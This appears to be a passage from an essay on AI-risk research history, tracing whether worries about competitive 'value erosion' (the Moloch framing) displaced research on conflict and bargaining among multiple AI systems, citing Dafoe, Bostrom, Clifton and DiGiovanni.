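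A year earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) had examined how technical AI research could do more to help humanity survive. Assadi lists this report, with the essays of Alexander, Bostrom and Hanson, among the few works that consider evolutionary futures at length. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict, also cites the report when describing its work on systems of many AIs, as an example of research that makes AI more cooperative for reasons other than preventing suffering. In this case, the two groups were reading and recommending each other's work.

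### The research agendas, 2013 to 2025

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was the most likely place for the Moloch framing to shape research. But its researchers were studying competition before the essay appeared, as their 2013 precipice model shows. The project Armstrong suggested in *Moloch* had not begun when he wrote.

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the institute, set out a larger programme in *AI Governance* (2018). He names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance and automated weapons might make totalitarian rule unshakeable, great powers might go to war, and superhuman systems might not share human values. Even if humanity escaped all of these, it could still suffer "systematic value erosion from competition".

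Dafoe's agenda, one of the first for research on governing AI, includes both war and value erosion. Dafoe explains in some detail how AI could cause a war. It might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, shift power from one country to another, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. These are dangers for governments that use AI. Clifton's agenda also covers how AI systems would behave if they did the bargaining themselves.

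Two years later, Dafoe developed both ideas in an essay also called *AI Governance* (2020). Its present-day examples of values that competition may be eroding include privacy and relative equality, and it cites Bostrom's 2004 paper and Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Dafoe also warns that when technology shifts power between countries, the resulting commitment problems can lead to war, which is Fearon's explanation applied to AI. Dafoe continued to write about value erosion and gave it its own section in a 2022 overview.

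Despite this interest, Dafoe also worked on cooperation. In 2020 he wrote "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a Future of Humanity Institute publication, with Edward Hughes and others. They proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a field of its own, covering problems from sharing a motorway to keeping the peace between countries. Dafoe also helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him.

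Dafoe's career suggests that his interest in cooperation came from his earlier research on war rather than from the worry about value erosion. Before working on AI, he was a social scientist who studied conflict between great powers and the theory that democracies rarely fight each other. He may have picked up the idea of value erosion later, from Bostrom and Hanson.

The 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers both topics. It treats conflict as one of the main ways groups of AI systems can fail, and lists both selection pressures and commitment problems among the underlying causes.

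Funding records are less informative. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanks the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. These funders supported a programme that covered both war and value erosion. The acknowledgement does not show what else they considered funding, or why they might have turned down work on bargaining between AIs.

### Other reasons for the lack of work on conflict

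The expectation that one AI would quickly overtake all the others probably did more than the Moloch framing to limit work on conflict, since an AI with no rivals has nobody to bargain with. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe observes that the people most worried about existential risk often prioritize scenarios with one or a few superintelligences. He suggests they do so because these scenarios include new and concrete ways for humans to lose all power.

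A blogger had made a similar complaint a few years before, noting that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 reviews on Amazon while Hanson's *The Age of Em* had 30, though reviews are a crude measure. After describing Bostrom's and Alexander's fears about competition, the blogger proposed using game theory and mechanism design to study futures with many AIs, and suggested that the "Gardener" Alexander hoped for might turn out to be a complicated set of agents and institutions. Alexander's essay gave at least this reader a reason to study how agents interact. The expectation of a single winner would also have discouraged work on selection, so it can explain why both subjects had few researchers but not why one had fewer than the other.

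Some people thought conflict would largely subside without dedicated efforts to prevent it. In a reply to the blogger, one commenter expected society to keep getting better at making and enforcing deals, and violence to keep declining. The commenter also thought alignment research would address most of the problems in the post.

This has some merit, because an AI that understands Fearon's argument has a good reason to look for a settlement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably find ways to make conflict less harmful. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Examples include surrogate goals and agreements to honour the outcome of a simulated war if talks fail. Neither requires the parties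 to agree on what is fair, and neither has to change how much each party demands.

But DiGiovanni thinks that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, could close off these options by mistake. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could check what the other had done. A well-meant safety rule could also close off options. Suppose a developer forbids an AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could give that approval. The AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, so later threats would be against things that matter. The plan is to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. DiGiovanni admits that the results may be weak evidence about future systems, and that researchers still don't fully understand when an agent would choose to take part in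 such schemes.

Doubts like these could have put off researchers and funders from the start. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that AI systems might be far more capable than people overall without being much better at making commitments. A useful method would have to work for many kinds of contract, not only where circumstances happen to make a promise easy to keep. Clifton's agenda adds that research on commitments could backfire, because methods that make promises believable also make threats believable. It also cites criticism that Cold War strategists did harm by relying on idealised models of rational behaviour.

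These are fair reasons for caution, but stopping value erosion was no easier. Assadi warns that it may also be intractable, and that trying may increase other risks. A funder who avoided research on conflict because it seemed hopeless would have had little reason to prefer research on controlling global competition.

Research on AI conflict also came largely from people with an unusual priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk exists to reduce "s-risks", which it defines as risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. It considers conflict one of the most important and neglected sources of such suffering, and is especially worried about threats, since making an effective threat means threatening whatever the target most wants to avoid. Someone whose main concern is human extinction may accept this and still work on something else. When a reader expressed scepticism about DiGiovanni's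 plan online, the reply was that it was written for people who already shared the centre's general priorities. The centre has tried to widen its appeal by arguing that more cooperative AI would be good for everyone who cares about the long-run future.

### How strong is the case for influence?

The worry about competition shaped what several authors wrote about coordination, and some of this influence is easy to document. Dafoe cites Bostrom and Hanson on value erosion, and Critch credits Alexander with the idea of an economy that runs without people. Bostrom raises the subject of bargaining among AIs but drops it to discuss the singleton.

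Showing that the framing also drew people away from conflict would require evidence that someone was ready to do or fund work on conflict but chose competition instead. It is hard to find anyone who says they did this. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls conflict neglected but does not blame writing about Moloch. Clifton's agenda appeared fifteen years after Bostrom's paper and five years after Alexander's essay, but that gap could be explained either by the framing causing a delay or by hardly anyone working on the long-term risks of AI in the meantime.

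An author's preference for a single dominant power is also poor evidence of Malthusian influence, because Bostrom and Clifton came to a similar idea from different problems. Clifton, starting from conflict, writes that a world with one dominant actor seems preferable at first sight because that actor would have nobody to fight. He adds that research on international relations suggests the matter is not so simple.

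The evidence that the framing displaced work on conflict is weak. It is plausible, though also an inference, that Bostrom and Alexander taught their readers to think of coordination as stopping a race, usually through a higher authority. That view leaves out practical questions about how AI systems should deal with one another, such as what a system should reveal before a negotiation or how it should respond to blackmail. The people who took up those questions in most detail were mainly worried about suffering, and they relied more on Fearon than on Malthus.

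Interviews with researchers and funders active between 2014 and 2019 could test both claims, particularly if the funders still have the proposals they rejected. Citations could also help: if the framing narrowed people's attention, papers on worlds with many AIs that cite Alexander should discuss private information and commitment problems less often than similar papers that don't cite him. Critch's and Dafoe's work would count against that prediction, but two authors are too few to settle it.
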